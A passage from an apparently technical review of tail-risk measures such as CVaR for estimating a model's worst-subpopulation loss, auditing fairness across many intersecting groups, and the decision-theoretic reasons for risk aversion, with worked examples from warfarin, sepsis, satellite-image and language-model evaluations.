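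The best α was also far above the value recommended in theory. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA peaked for both trimmed methods at an α of about 0.25, roughly 30 times the smallest group's share. At that α, even without trimming, the upper bound on the smallest group's loss is about 30 times CVaR, so that bound can't explain the improvement.

In practice, these methods reduce the number of group labels a developer needs, but some are still required. A modest labelled sample may not be enough. A group that makes up 0.8% of the population contributes about 80 cases to a validation set of 10,000, and an accuracy estimated from 80 cases has a standard error of about five percentage points. If a developer uses such estimates to choose among 30 passes through the data, the choice will depend partly on chance.

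## Estimating a model's loss on its worst subpopulation

Evaluating a finished model is easier than training it, because the model's losses on a test set are fixed and the evaluator only has to find the subpopulation with the highest average loss. Li and colleagues developed a method for this that needs only the losses and some attributes of each case, so it works even for neural networks that would take too much computation to train robustly.

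### The target and the certificate

The simplest tail measure, which Löhr and colleagues use, averages the highest individual losses, including those that are flukes. Li and colleagues instead use the conditional risk μ(Z), the expected loss among cases with the same core attributes Z, such as age, race or region. The evaluator chooses these attributes, and the target is

W_α = CVaR_α(μ(Z)).

A model's worst-subpopulation loss is its highest average loss on any subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the population and can be selected using Z alone.

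The size of a known group can help in choosing α. Li and colleagues give the example of an evaluator who wants good predictions for patients of every race aged 50 or over. In their data on the blood thinner warfarin, the smallest of these groups makes up 5% of patients, so they set α at 0.05.

An evaluator who can't choose a subpopulation size can fix the highest acceptable loss instead. The certificate α* is then the smallest α at which W_α stays within that limit. If Z is the group in the running example and the limit is 0.375, α* is 0.4. No subpopulation with at least 40% of the people has an average loss above 0.375, but some smaller ones do. A small α* is better, because it means that only small subpopulations can have an unacceptable loss. α* depends heavily on the limit, rising to 0.55 if the limit is 0.30 and falling to 0 if it is 0.60.

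### Predicting the losses and correcting the predictions

Nobody observes μ(Z) directly. Each test case supplies one loss, and with continuous attributes no two people may share the same Z. Li and colleagues therefore estimate the target in five steps:

1. Divide the test set into several parts and set one aside. On the rest, fit a regression that predicts the loss from Z. Any machine learning method will do, provided it minimises squared error, because the best prediction under squared error is the conditional mean.
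2. On the same data, find the threshold q that separates the highest share α of predicted losses from the others.
3. On the part set aside, compute the CVaR of the predicted losses.
4. Add a correction for prediction error. This is 1/α times the average of (actual loss − predicted loss) over the part set aside, counting cases with a predicted loss below q as zero.
5. Repeat with each part in turn and average the results.

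The rotation uses all the data without letting any case's own loss influence its prediction. The test cases must also be independent of the data used to train the model.

Suppose the regression predicts a loss for each group that is halfway between the group's true loss and the mean. For groups A to E, it predicts 0.125, 0.15, 0.15, 0.175 and 0.40. At α = 0.2, the CVaR of these predictions is 0.40, below the true 0.60. Group E's actual losses exceed the predictions by 0.20 on average, so the correction adds 0.20 and brings the estimate to 0.60.

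This works because the predicted losses cancel. When exactly a share α of cases lies above the threshold, the corrected estimate equals the average actual loss of the people the regression predicted to be worst served. The regression therefore only has to identify the people who are worst served. If it mistakenly ranks group D above group E, the corrected estimate is D's loss of 0.15.

Apart from sampling error and error in the threshold, mistakes of this kind can only lower the estimate. The people the regression selects form a subpopulation with share α, so their expected loss can't exceed the true maximum. This is a problem for someone who wants to certify that a model is safe, because an underestimate can make an unsafe model look safe.

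The certificate has less protection because Li and colleagues estimate α* from the uncorrected CVaR. With the timid regression and an acceptable loss of 0.375, the estimate of α* is 0.225 instead of 0.4. The certificate would then wrongly clear the subpopulation made up of group E and a quarter of group D, which has a share of 0.25 and an average loss of 0.51. An evaluator could avoid this error by computing the corrected CVaR estimate at many values of α and finding where it crosses the acceptable loss.

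### Why a rough regression is enough

Suppose every predicted loss is within ε of the true conditional risk. The uncorrected estimate can then be wrong by as much as ε. The corrected estimate is wrong only if the regression selects the wrong people, which can happen only among people whose conditional risks are close to the threshold. If conditional risks are spread smoothly around the threshold, the share of people this close is proportional to ε. Each wrong selection adds an error that is also proportional to ε, so the total error is proportional to ε².

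Flexible regressions usually converge more slowly than a simple average, whose error shrinks like 1/√n. If the regression's error ε shrinks like n^(−1/3), then with a million cases ε is about 0.01 and ε² is about 0.0001, ignoring constants. Ordinary sampling error is about 0.001, so the regression's error would dominate the total error of the uncorrected estimate but be negligible in the corrected one.

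Li and colleagues prove that the corrected estimate is approximately normal in large samples, with an error of order 1/√n, which gives the evaluator a confidence interval. The proof makes three main assumptions:

- The losses have finite variance, both overall and among people with the same Z.
- The errors in the predicted losses and in the threshold shrink faster than n^(−1/3), and for the predictions this must hold uniformly over all values of Z.
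- The conditional risk has a positive density at the threshold.

The second is the hardest to satisfy, because a regression tends to be least accurate for rare combinations of attributes, and people with those combinations may have the highest losses. The third fails when Z takes only a few values, as in the running example at α = 0.3, where everyone in group D is exactly at the threshold.

The paper also gives finite-sample error bounds, but they are too loose to serve as practical error bars. One bound includes 2/α times the square root of the regression's excess squared error over the best regression of its type. At α = 0.05, an excess of only 0.0001 adds 0.40 to the bound. The bound also includes the distance between that best regression and the true conditional risk, which nobody can measure.

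### A disagreement about the threshold

Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, study a more general problem. The evaluator lists the attributes whose distribution may change and those whose distribution must stay fixed. The evaluator can then ask, for instance, how a diagnostic model would perform if doctors ordered more tests for the same patients. When no distribution has to stay fixed, they estimate the same quantity as Li and colleagues.

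The two estimators treat the threshold in the CVaR formula differently. Subbaswamy and colleagues estimate it on the data outside the held-out part and insert it into the formula. Li and colleagues choose the threshold that minimises the formula's value on the held-out part. They argue that the first approach needs a second correction, for errors in the threshold, that the proof behind it is wrong, and that the estimator "does not appear debiased".

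A calculation in Subbaswamy and colleagues' appendix counts against this criticism. The formula's derivative with respect to the threshold is 1 minus (the share of people above the threshold)/α, which is zero at the correct threshold because that share is then α. Small errors in the threshold therefore have a second-order effect, and no second correction is necessary. For example, if conditional risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and α = 0.2, the correct threshold is 0.80 and CVaR is 0.900. A threshold of 0.82 gives 0.901.

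Li and colleagues are right to object to the proof, which cites Danskin's theorem, a result about optimised quantities, for an expression that contains no optimisation. But the derivative is zero at the correct threshold without that theorem, as long as the conditional risk has a density there. Both papers make this assumption. For attributes with only a few values, Subbaswamy and colleagues avoid the assumption by adding a tiny random number to each predicted loss, which breaks the ties and changes the target by at most the size of the largest number added.

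Both estimators have a more serious weakness when α is small. Subbaswamy and colleagues warn that a regression designed to avoid overfitting may smooth over rare regions with high losses, and so underestimate the worst-case loss unless the dataset is large.

### The choice of attributes

The measured worst case depends on Z as well as on the model. Suppose half of group E has a loss of 1.00 and the other half 0.20. At α = 0.1, four evaluators who test the same model with different attributes get four different worst-case losses.

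| Attributes Z | W_α at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| Groups, with D and E merged | 0.375 |
| The five groups | 0.60 |
| The five groups, with E split into its halves | 1.00 |

As with named groups, coarser attributes can never raise the worst-subpopulation loss. *Treatment Effect Risk* (Kallus, 2022) proves the equivalent result for a policy's effects on individuals. The average effect on the worst-affected 10% of individuals is at least as bad as the average effect on the worst 10% selected by recorded attributes.

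A footnote extends the result to every coherent risk measure, but this requires a further condition such as law invariance. Suppose two equally common kinds of people share the same Z, and the first kind has a loss of 0 and the second a loss of 1. A measure that counts only the first kind gives 0 for the individual losses, but 0.5 after losses are averaged over people with the same Z.

Kallus also limits how much the recorded attributes can hide. In terms of losses, the CVaR of individual losses exceeds W_α by at most

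(average standard deviation of the loss among people with the same Z)/(2α).

In the example above, if Z is the five groups, the standard deviation is 0.40 within group E and 0 elsewhere, so the average is 0.08. At α = 0.1 the limit is 0.40, which equals the difference between 1.00 and 0.60. Kallus needs such a bound because nobody can observe one person's outcome both with and without a policy. With a prediction model, the evaluator can observe individual losses, and can report their mean and CVaR as lower and upper bounds on the worst-subpopulation loss for any choice of Z.

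The ceiling isn't necessarily the best answer. If Z includes all the features and the correct label, μ(Z) is just the individual loss, including chance errors, and with losses of 0 or 1 the result again depends only on the overall error rate. Finer attributes also make the regression harder to fit. If a pattern within some region of Z can't be detected from the data, the regression averages over that region, and the evaluator gets the result for a coarser Z than the one reported.

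A high conditional risk may also mean that the task is hard. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) points out that the best achievable performance differs between groups of patients, which complicates any definition of the worst case. One remedy is to test an alternative on the same people, as Subbaswamy and colleagues did for a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They found the model's worst subpopulations, then measured the accuracy of qSOFA, a simple warning score already in clinical use, on those same patients. The model was significantly more accurate than qSOFA at every subpopulation size.

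However, accuracy is a weak measure for that comparison. Only 2.1% of the patients had sepsis, and the method kept this share fixed in every subpopulation, so a rule that never diagnoses sepsis would be 97.9% accurate in each one.

### Tests on patients

The sepsis study also checked an estimated worst case against data from a second hospital. Subbaswamy and colleagues took records of 10,000 emergency patients from Hospital A, held the distribution of demographics and sepsis fixed, and let the pattern of laboratory tests change. Doctors at Hospital A ordered the relevant test for 11% of patients. In the model's worst subpopulations, this rate rose as α fell, and at α = 0.39 it reached 23%, the rate at Hospital B. The model's accuracy at Hospital B was roughly equal to the estimated worst-case accuracy at that α, and well within the 95% confidence interval.

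The match is encouraging, but the researchers needed Hospital B's testing rate to choose α. Sepsis was also more common there (2.8% of patients), which might explain part of the fall in accuracy. The method's description of the worst subpopulations may be more useful, because it led to a warning that a hospital could act on. The smaller the subpopulation, the more weakly test orders were related to whether a patient had sepsis. Subbaswamy and colleagues concluded that the model would do worse at hospitals that test patients widely instead of selectively.

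Li and colleagues' medical example uses warfarin data from 4,788 patients. The right dose can vary tenfold between patients, and doctors often find it by trial and error. Earlier research had found that linear regression predicts the dose at least as well on average as more complicated methods. To test whether this also held for the worst-served patients, Li and colleagues compared linear regression, ridge regression, random forests and boosted trees, using squared error on the square root of the dose. Z contained every available feature, including genetic markers.

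The four models performed about equally well at all the subpopulation sizes tested, down to α = 0.05. This supports choosing linear regression, the simplest. But all four had much higher losses on the worst subpopulations, up to six times the average. Since the loss is a squared error, the root-mean-square error was up to about 2.4 times as large there as overall.

An α of 0.05 corresponds to about 240 of the 4,788 patients, and the regression had to identify them from dozens of attributes. The paper's error bars show the variation over 50 random runs on the same dataset, so they leave out most of the uncertainty about new patients. With so small a sample, moderate differences between the models could easily go undetected. The large gap between the tail and the average is better supported, especially since errors in selecting the tail tend to make the estimate too low.

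### Tests on satellite images

The warfarin comparison left the choice of model unchanged, but in the second experiment the tail measure and the average loss favoured different models. The task was to sort satellite images into 62 types of building or land use. Li and colleagues evaluated four models on images from 2002 to 2013, then checked them on 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018. For the main comparison, Z included location, region, year, cloud cover and the correct label.

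DenseNet and DPN-68 are image classifiers pretrained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The ERM version of DenseNet minimises average loss, while the IRM version adds a penalty meant to make the model work equally well across regions and periods. CLIP WiSE-FT averages the weights of CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and text, with those of a version adapted to satellite images.

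| Model | Accuracy, 2002–2013 | Loss, 2002–2013 | Loss, 2016–2018 | Loss, Africa 2016–2018 | Accuracy, Africa 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 61% | 2.78 | 2.84 | 3.08 | 38% |
| DenseNet ERM | 61% | 2.78 | 3.50 | 5.41 | 33% |
| DenseNet IRM | 59% | 2.44 | 2.94 | 4.46 | 31% |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 2.75 | 3.55 | 5.61 | 31% |

DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss on the earlier images, but CLIP WiSE-FT did better on the tail measure, by a margin that grew as α fell. The tail measure's ranking held on the later images, most clearly in Africa.

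However, the average loss favoured DenseNet IRM only because Li and colleagues had deliberately raised CLIP's average loss. It was originally 1.6 on the earlier images, by far the lowest of the four models. They rescaled CLIP's scores so that its average loss matched that of the worst of the other models. Rescaling changes how confident a model's predictions are but not which label comes first. They wanted to see whether the tail measure could still identify the more robust model. A developer with the original models would have chosen CLIP from the average loss alone.

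The rescaling probably also helped CLIP in the tail. Between the earlier images and the later African ones, its accuracy fell from 61% to 38%, but its loss rose only from 2.78 to 3.08. This suggests that the rescaling made its predictions very cautious, and cross-entropy, the loss used here, is highest for confident mistakes. A model that gives each of the 62 labels the same probability has a loss of 4.13 on every image, and therefore a worst-case loss of 4.13 at every α. The other three models all had a higher average loss than that on the African images. CLIP was still the better choice there, since its accuracy was five to seven percentage points higher than theirs, but its advantage was smaller than the losses suggest.

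The appendix contains two more comparisons between an ImageNet model and a version of CLIP. In each, the two models differ by at most one percentage point in accuracy and 0.01 in average loss.

| Model | Loss, 2002–2013 | W_α at α = 0.1 | Loss, 2016–2018 | Accuracy, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-24 | 2.84 | 3.47 | 2.85 | 45% |
| ResNet-18 | 2.84 | 5.05 | 3.36 | 40% |
| CLIP WiSE-27 | 3.07 | 3.54 | 3.08 | 48% |
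| VGG-11 | 3.06 | 6.07 | 3.68 | 45% |

The tail measure again correctly predicted which model would do better later. But every success in the two tables comes from ranking a version of CLIP above a model trained on ImageNet, so this is closer to one observation than to five. Li and colleagues included CLIP because other researchers had already found it robust. The tail measure also ranked ResNet-18 and VGG-11 correctly, but so did the average loss. A convincing test would need dozens of models of different origins to check whether the tail measure predicts later performance better than average loss and accuracy do together.

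The estimates are also less certain than they appear. The main text says they come from the corrected procedure, but the appendix says they average the results of two uncorrected ones. The appendix also reports that the regression underestimated the most extreme losses, more so for the ImageNet models than for CLIP. If so, the true gap in the tail was even wider than estimated.

The choice of Z affected the worst-case losses here too. Adding the correct label to region and year raised them sharply for all the models, because some types of land use are much harder to recognise than others. Replacing the labels with a numerical description of their meaning made little further difference.

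### Tails in the evaluation of language models

Several evaluations in 2026 applied tail measures to language models. In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) gave 901 socially sensitive prompts to 11 models. Three language models scored each response for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information. The researchers combined these scores into one number on a logarithmic scale and computed its CVaR at α = 0.05, the average over the worst 45 or so prompts. The CVaR ranged from 1.69 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 8.40 for the largest Llama 3.1 model.

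They report that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in tail risk, but their table of results doesn't show this. Every pair of models whose tail risks differ by at least a factor of two has average risks that differ by at least a factor of 2.8. The tail measure added almost nothing to a choice among these 11 models, because it ranks them in the same order as average risk does, except that Gemini 1.5 Pro (average 0.46, tail 3.50) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (average 0.45, tail 3.78) swap places.

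Abhishek and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Two of the judges were also among the models tested, and one of them had the best score. A model can get a low score by refusing to answer. Models with neighbouring scores are often statistically indistinguishable, so the paper recommends sorting models into tiers instead of ranking them.

Evaluators can't learn much about very rare failures from a fixed list of prompts. If a model behaves badly on one prompt in 10,000, an evaluator needs about a million random prompts to see 100 examples. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses sequential Monte Carlo, a sampling method that moves in stages towards more severe behaviour. The method keeps track of how probable the prompts are under a stated distribution, whereas a simple search for failures shows only that they exist. The paper tested ten open-weight models on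 two kinds of behaviour and two frontier models on one kind, excessive output. It found risky behaviour in all twelve models, and each further stage uncovered more severe responses.

This evaluation reaches further than the others from 2026 because it can explore tails that no ordinary test set contains. Its results still depend on the distribution of prompts, so a different mix of users would have a different worst 1%. The paper's definition of a tail reflects this, since it depends jointly on the model, the measure of behaviour and the inputs.

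Another way to learn about rare failures is to fit a curve to the worst observed cases and extrapolate. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, tested whether the tail index, which describes how heavy a tail is, adds information beyond the mean and a standard measure of the tail's size. Before looking at the results, Zhou fixed checks that included whether the curve fits the data and whether the estimate stays stable when the tail's cut-off moves. On toxicity scores from two types of scorer, the checks exposed three kinds of false positive, and the main claim about the tail's shape failed with both types. These results are a reason to distrust extrapolation, but they don't undermine CVaR, which averages losses that the evaluator has observed.

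All three papers study the worst prompts or responses, which may come from every kind of user. To find the users a language model serves worst, an evaluator would have to record attributes such as their language, age or dialect, and average the scores of similar users before looking at the tail. That would take far more than 901 prompts, because the worst 5% of 901 is only about 45 prompts, spread over many combinations of attributes.

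## Auditing performance gaps across many intersecting groups

An evaluator with data on people's attributes can also compare named groups, including intersections such as older women with public insurance, but there are soon too many intersections for the amount of data. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026) examined a model that predicts patients' deaths, across 30 combinations of ethnicity, gender and insurance. The groups had between 9 and 817 patients, with a median of five deaths per group. The share of deaths that the model predicted ranged from 0.33 to 1.00. In a group with five deaths, missing one more death lowers this share by 0.20, so part of the range is noise, as the paper acknowledges.

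Ten binary attributes make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 groups. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) gives a European example with 2,592 groups: three binary attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities.

### The cost of testing the largest gap

*Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) examines how much data such an audit needs when each loss is 0 or 1. A group's gap is the absolute difference between its average loss and the overall average. The auditor tests whether the largest gap is zero or at least a threshold ε.

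They prove that with K groups of equal size and randomly drawn cases, every reliable test needs a sample of order K/ε². Suppose all groups have an error rate of 50%, except perhaps one whose rate is higher by ε. Detecting the difference takes about 1/ε² cases from that group, and only one case in K comes from it. With 1,024 groups and ε = 0.05, K/ε² is 409,600. The explicit bound in their proof gives a minimum of about 134,000 cases for an error probability of 1%.

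### CVaR of the gaps

The paper proposes replacing the largest gap with the CVaR of the gaps. The auditor gives each group a weight w_g, such as its population share or 1/K, and averages the largest gaps over a tail mass α. (The paper defines α as 1 minus the tail mass.) With equal weights, the result equals the largest gap at α = 1/K and never exceeds it.

The formula includes only whole groups, so it leaves out any group whose weight exceeds α. In the running example at α = 0.1, no group fits into the tail, so the metric is 0. When whole groups fill the tail exactly, the metric equals the ordinary CVaR of the gaps and is a coherent risk measure of them.

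The metric isn't coherent as a function of the group losses. In the running example, the gaps of groups A to E from the mean of 0.20 are 0.15, 0.10, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.40. At α = 0.4 the metric averages the two largest gaps, which gives (0.40 + 0.15)/2 = 0.275. The smaller of these two gaps belongs to group A, the best served. If group A's loss falls from 0.05 to 0, the mean falls to 0.19 and the metric rises to (0.41 + 0.19)/2 = 0.30, although no group is worse off. Like the parity gap, the metric violates monotonicity and translation equivariance and can reward levelling down.

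Monteiro Paes and colleagues say they adopt their definition from Williamson and Menon. But Williamson and Menon apply CVaR to the group losses themselves, and at α = 0.4 that CVaR is 0.375 both before and after group A's improvement.

### A test that counts pairs

Estimating the CVaR of the gaps could still take a great deal of data, so the proposed test only decides between a value of zero and a value of at least ε. It uses the variance of the group losses,

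V = Σ w_g L_g² − (Σ w_g L_g)²,

where L_g is group g's average loss. V is the weighted average of the squared gaps. Within the tail, the average squared gap is at least the square of the average gap, so V is at least α × CVaR². If the CVaR is at least ε, V is at least αε², and if every gap is zero, so is V. The test estimates V and reports a violation when the estimate reaches αε²/2, halfway between the two.

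Two cases from a group are enough for an unbiased estimate of L_g². If a group has M cases and S errors, S(S − 1)/(M(M − 1)) is the share of pairs in which both cases are errors, and its expected value is L_g². A group with fewer than two cases contributes nothing to this part of the estimate, so the test divides each group's contribution by the probability of drawing at least two cases from it.

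The test can work with fewer cases than groups because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of cases. Among n random cases from K equal groups, about n²/(2K) pairs share a group, so the number of cases needed to obtain such pairs grows like √K instead of K. With 1,024 groups, 46 cases already give one such pair on average, as in the birthday problem.

The test has no guarantee when the CVaR lies between zero and ε, which is where many real models will be. At α = 0.25 and ε = 0.05, the threshold for V is 0.00031. Suppose half the groups have an error rate of 11.8% and half have 8.2%. Every gap is 0.018, but V is 0.00032, so with unlimited data the test would report a CVaR of at least 0.05. A reported violation therefore doesn't prove that any group has a gap of 0.05 or more.

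### When the test saves data

The amount of data depends on how the auditor collects it. In weighted sampling, the auditor draws cases independently and can choose how often each group comes up. The best choice in the paper makes group g's frequency proportional to w_g^(2/3), and the sufficient sample is then of order

√N/(αε²) + N^(1/3)/(α²ε⁴), where N = (Σ w_g^(2/3))³.

N is an effective number of groups, and its base-2 logarithm is the Rényi entropy of order 2/3. N equals K when all weights are equal and is smaller otherwise. With ten independent attributes that each apply to 5% of people, N is only about 18. For equal weights, a more general formula in the same corollary removes the factor N^(1/3) from the second term.

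In attribute-specific sampling, the auditor selects groups with probabilities proportional to their weights and takes two cases from each. Every selected group supplies a pair, so the bound is of order 1/(α²ε⁴) regardless of the number of groups. The table ignores constants and assumes equal groups, α = 0.25 and ε = 0.05.

| Groups | Largest-gap test | CVaR test, weighted sampling | CVaR test, attribute-specific sampling |
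|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.41 million | 2.61 million | 2.56 million |
| 6,400 | 2.56 million | 2.69 million | 2.56 million |
| 1,048,576 | 419 million | 4.20 million | 2.56 million |

Attribute-specific sampling needs fewer samples than the largest-gap test only when K exceeds 1/(αε)², which is 6,400 here. Weighted sampling breaks even at about 6,700 groups, or at more than half a million if the auditor relies on the published bound with its extra factor. An audit of ten binary attributes, which form 1,024 groups, would therefore gain nothing from either method at these settings. But at ε = 0.3, attribute-specific sampling breaks even at about 180 groups.

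The 6,400 figure is optimistic. Two cases per selected group can add up to 2.56 million only if there are at least 1.28 million groups. The theorem therefore requires each group's weight to be at most a small constant times ε⁴. Even if that constant were 1, ε = 0.05 would require 160,000 equally weighted groups. The proof for weighted sampling also assumes that the expected number of cases from each group is at most one.

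With the large constants in the appendix, attribute-specific sampling at these settings needs about 65 billion cases for an error probability of 1%. The number is this high more because the inequalities are loose than because the problem is hard, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that a standard refinement would reduce the number of cases needed for a small error probability. They also prove that, with equal groups and random draws, no test can succeed with fewer than about (1 − α)²√K/(√α ε²) cases, which is about 14,000 for 1,024 groups, ignoring constants. There may therefore be a test that needs far fewer cases than the proofs can currently guarantee.

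### The group that the test misses

Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 equal groups at α = 0.25 and ε = 0.05. One group has a gap of 0.5 and the rest have gaps near zero. The tail contains 250 groups, so the CVaR of the gaps is about 0.5/250 = 0.002, far below 0.05. The variance V is 0.00025, also below the threshold of 0.00031, so the auditor would find no violation even with unlimited data. V is more sensitive than CVaR to a single extreme group, and a gap above about 0.56 would push V over the threshold. But an auditor who samples only some of the groups may never draw a case from the group with the large gap.

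Monteiro Paes and colleagues concede that the method may overlook rare groups, but expect this to be uncommon in practice. That is doubtful for intersectional audits, which often aim to find a problem confined to one combination of attributes. The auditor can give a group more weight, but this helps only if they already suspect that group. At a weight of 5%, a gap of 0.5 in that group is enough by itself to make the CVaR at least 0.10.

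Himmelreich and colleagues make a related objection to an earlier rule by Kearns and colleagues, which multiplies each group's gap by its population share. With a tolerance of 0.01, a group below 1% of the population can have any gap and still pass. They argue that a standard of fairness shouldn't be lower for small groups, which may include groups that have faced discrimination historically. The CVaR of the gaps has the same weakness when the weights are population shares. Since gaps can't exceed 1, a group with a share below αε, or 1.25% in the example, can't raise the metric to ε alone. Himmelreich and colleagues add that the size-weighted rule discourages data collection, because more cases from a badly served minority raise its share of the data and make it harder for the model to pass.

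### Simulated audits

The paper's experiments use only simulated data. The main experiments use ten binary attributes to define 1,024 groups. A randomly chosen fifth of the groups receive a positive prediction 5% of the time, and the others 50% of the time. The audit looks for differences in these rates.

When all groups were equally large, attribute-specific sampling separated fair from unfair models almost perfectly with 100 cases, while none of the other methods did so with 1,500. When each attribute applied to only 5% of people, weighted sampling worked best. With 512 cases, it could keep false alarms below 10% while missing a little over 20% of violations. This fits the theory, since the effective number of groups is small when attributes are rare.

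These simulations favour the CVaR test. When the groups are equal, a fifth of them have a gap of 0.36, so the violation is large and widespread, and the paper includes no example where only one group is badly served. The competing largest-gap test is also weak at this sample size. It compares the average of every sampled group with the overall average, even if the sample contains only one case from that group. The average of one case is 0 or 1, so a model that treats all groups alike would appear to have large gaps.

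Monteiro Paes and colleagues also calculate how many groups an audit could handle with 50,000 cases and ε = 0.1. They allow an error probability of 45%, barely better than a coin toss. The ceiling for the largest gap is about 200,000 groups, so 18 binary attributes are too many. For CVaR at a tail mass of 0.1, the ceiling is at least 39 million groups. Both ceilings come from impossibility results, so an audit with fewer groups may still fail.

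### Tests for one group at a time

Later work mostly keeps the groups separate and reports how uncertain each result is. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard large-sample test when a group has enough cases and a Bayesian one otherwise. It also calculates when a group is too small for any disparity to be statistically significant. If a model rejects 30% of people overall, a group of ten needs at least six rejections to count as significantly disadvantaged. If the model rejects 90%, a group needs at least 35 members to count, even if all of them are rejected.

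Testing many groups also produces false alarms. At the 5% level, 1,024 tests of a model that performs equally well on every group would flag about 50 groups. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are wrong. For an unlimited collection of subpopulations, the paper suggests using one part of the data to find a short list of groups with suspected gaps and the other part to test them.

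Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, control false flags in the same way with a faster method. In the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, they flagged African-American men under 25 for a high rate of positive predictions and Caucasian women for a low one. They also issue a "certificate of fairness" when the data don't show a significant disparity. This is risky for small groups, because an auditor with less data is more likely to issue the certificate.

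Himmelreich and colleagues offer a stricter alternative that puts the burden of proof on the model. In terms of error rates, their method computes an upper confidence limit for each group and reports the highest. A group with an observed error rate of 10% has a limit of about 17% with 50 cases and 12% with 1,000. A high error rate in a single group can raise the reported limit, and reducing another group's errors doesn't make the model look worse. The simple formula fails for tiny groups, though. A group with one case and no errors gets a limit of zero, so an auditor would need an interval designed for small samples.

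The measure also does not treat equal performance as the ideal. A gap of zero is the wrong benchmark if the best achievable performance differs between groups, as *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) also argues. In that case, an auditor with enough data would reject the hypothesis of a zero gap for almost any model.

*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) estimates each group's performance from a regression fitted to all groups' data, not just from that group's own cases, and finds this considerably more accurate, especially for small groups. With ten binary attributes, a regression without interactions requires estimating 11 coefficients instead of 1,024 group averages. Such a regression would miss a problem that exists only at one intersection. The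 paper's goodness-of-fit tests can help detect this, but only if the affected group has enough cases.

An auditor who can choose what to test may need less data. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, choose queries that compare the model's outputs across groups to find the largest difference in average output. Their bound on the number of queries grows like 1/ε instead of 1/ε². The bound also depends on the complexity of the comparisons that the assumed class of models can produce, so this reduction requires knowing something about the model in advance. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) searches for a badly served subgroup above a minimum size and directs later samples towards the groups that look worst. When the auditor has to generate test cases artificially, a failed search provides little evidence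 about groups that the generator rarely produces.

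## Risk aversion, doubt about probabilities and priority for the worst off

In the running example, CVaR at α = 0.4 is 0.375, almost twice the mean of 0.20. It gives half the weight to group D, half to group E and none to the other three. An evaluator who reports this number needs a reason for weighting the groups that way. The reason could be caution about risks whose probabilities are known, doubt about which distribution is right, or a belief that people who fare badly have a stronger claim. All three can lead to the same formula, but they need different evidence and arguments.

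### One number, three reasons

Suppose a patient is considering a treatment with five equally likely results, whose losses are 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.60. She knows and trusts these probabilities, but she is cautious, so she judges the treatment by the average loss over the worst 40% of results, which is (0.15 + 0.60)/2 = 0.375.

A hospital plans to use a model whose average losses on five groups of patients are the same five numbers. Each group makes up a fifth of the hospital's patients today, but next year's mix is uncertain. The hospital considers every mix in which no group exceeds half of the patients. The worst is half group D and half group E, with an expected loss of 0.375.

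A health agency knows that each group will make up exactly a fifth of the patients, so it has no doubt about the mix. It thinks a loss matters more when it falls on people who fare badly, so it averages the loss over the worst-off two fifths of patients and also gets 0.375.

The patient and the agency average over the same tail, and by the duality theorem the hospital's worst case equals that average. But a reliable forecast of next year's patients would change the hospital's number without affecting the agency's argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) likewise treats risk aversion and imprecise probabilities as separate challenges to expected utility theory, the standard view that a rational person maximises the probability-weighted average of utility. Neither risk aversion nor imprecise probabilities provides the agency's reason,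 which is moral.

### Doubt about which distribution is right

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described two urns that each hold 100 balls, each red or black. The first has 50 of each colour, and the second has an unknown mix. A person names a colour and wins $100 if the ball drawn has that colour. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on the first urn. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn explains this, because someone who is indifferent between its colours must give each a probability of 0.5, which makes the two urns equally good.

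The rule that Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed in *Maxmin expected utility* (1989) does explain it. A person considers a set of probability distributions, computes an option's expected utility under each, and judges the option by the lowest. Suppose the set for the second urn contains every probability of red from 0.3 to 0.7, and utility is proportional to money. A bet on either colour is then worth $30, compared with $50 for the first urn. If we use losses instead of utilities, the lowest expected utility becomes the highest expected loss, which is a distributionally robust loss.

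Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the set from axioms about preferences. Under one axiom, which is another form of the convexity axiom, a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either. For example, someone who bets half the stake on red and half on black in the second urn gets $50 whatever happens, which is better than either bet alone. Under another axiom, which corresponds to translation equivariance and positive homogeneity, mixing two options with the same sure outcome doesn't change which is better.

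The statistician Peter Walley reached the same mathematics through prices. Bruno de Finetti had earlier identified a person's probability for an event with the price at which they would either buy or sell a bet on it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* explains, de Finetti assumed that anyone unwilling to buy a bet at some price must be happy to sell it at that price. Walley dropped this assumption in a 1991 book. In terms of losses, his upper prevision is the lowest payment for which someone would take on an uncertain loss, and his lower prevision is the most they would pay to be rid of it. For a loss of $100 if the second urn produces a red ball, these prices are $70 and $30. At prices in between, the person would neither take on the loss nor pay to be rid of it.

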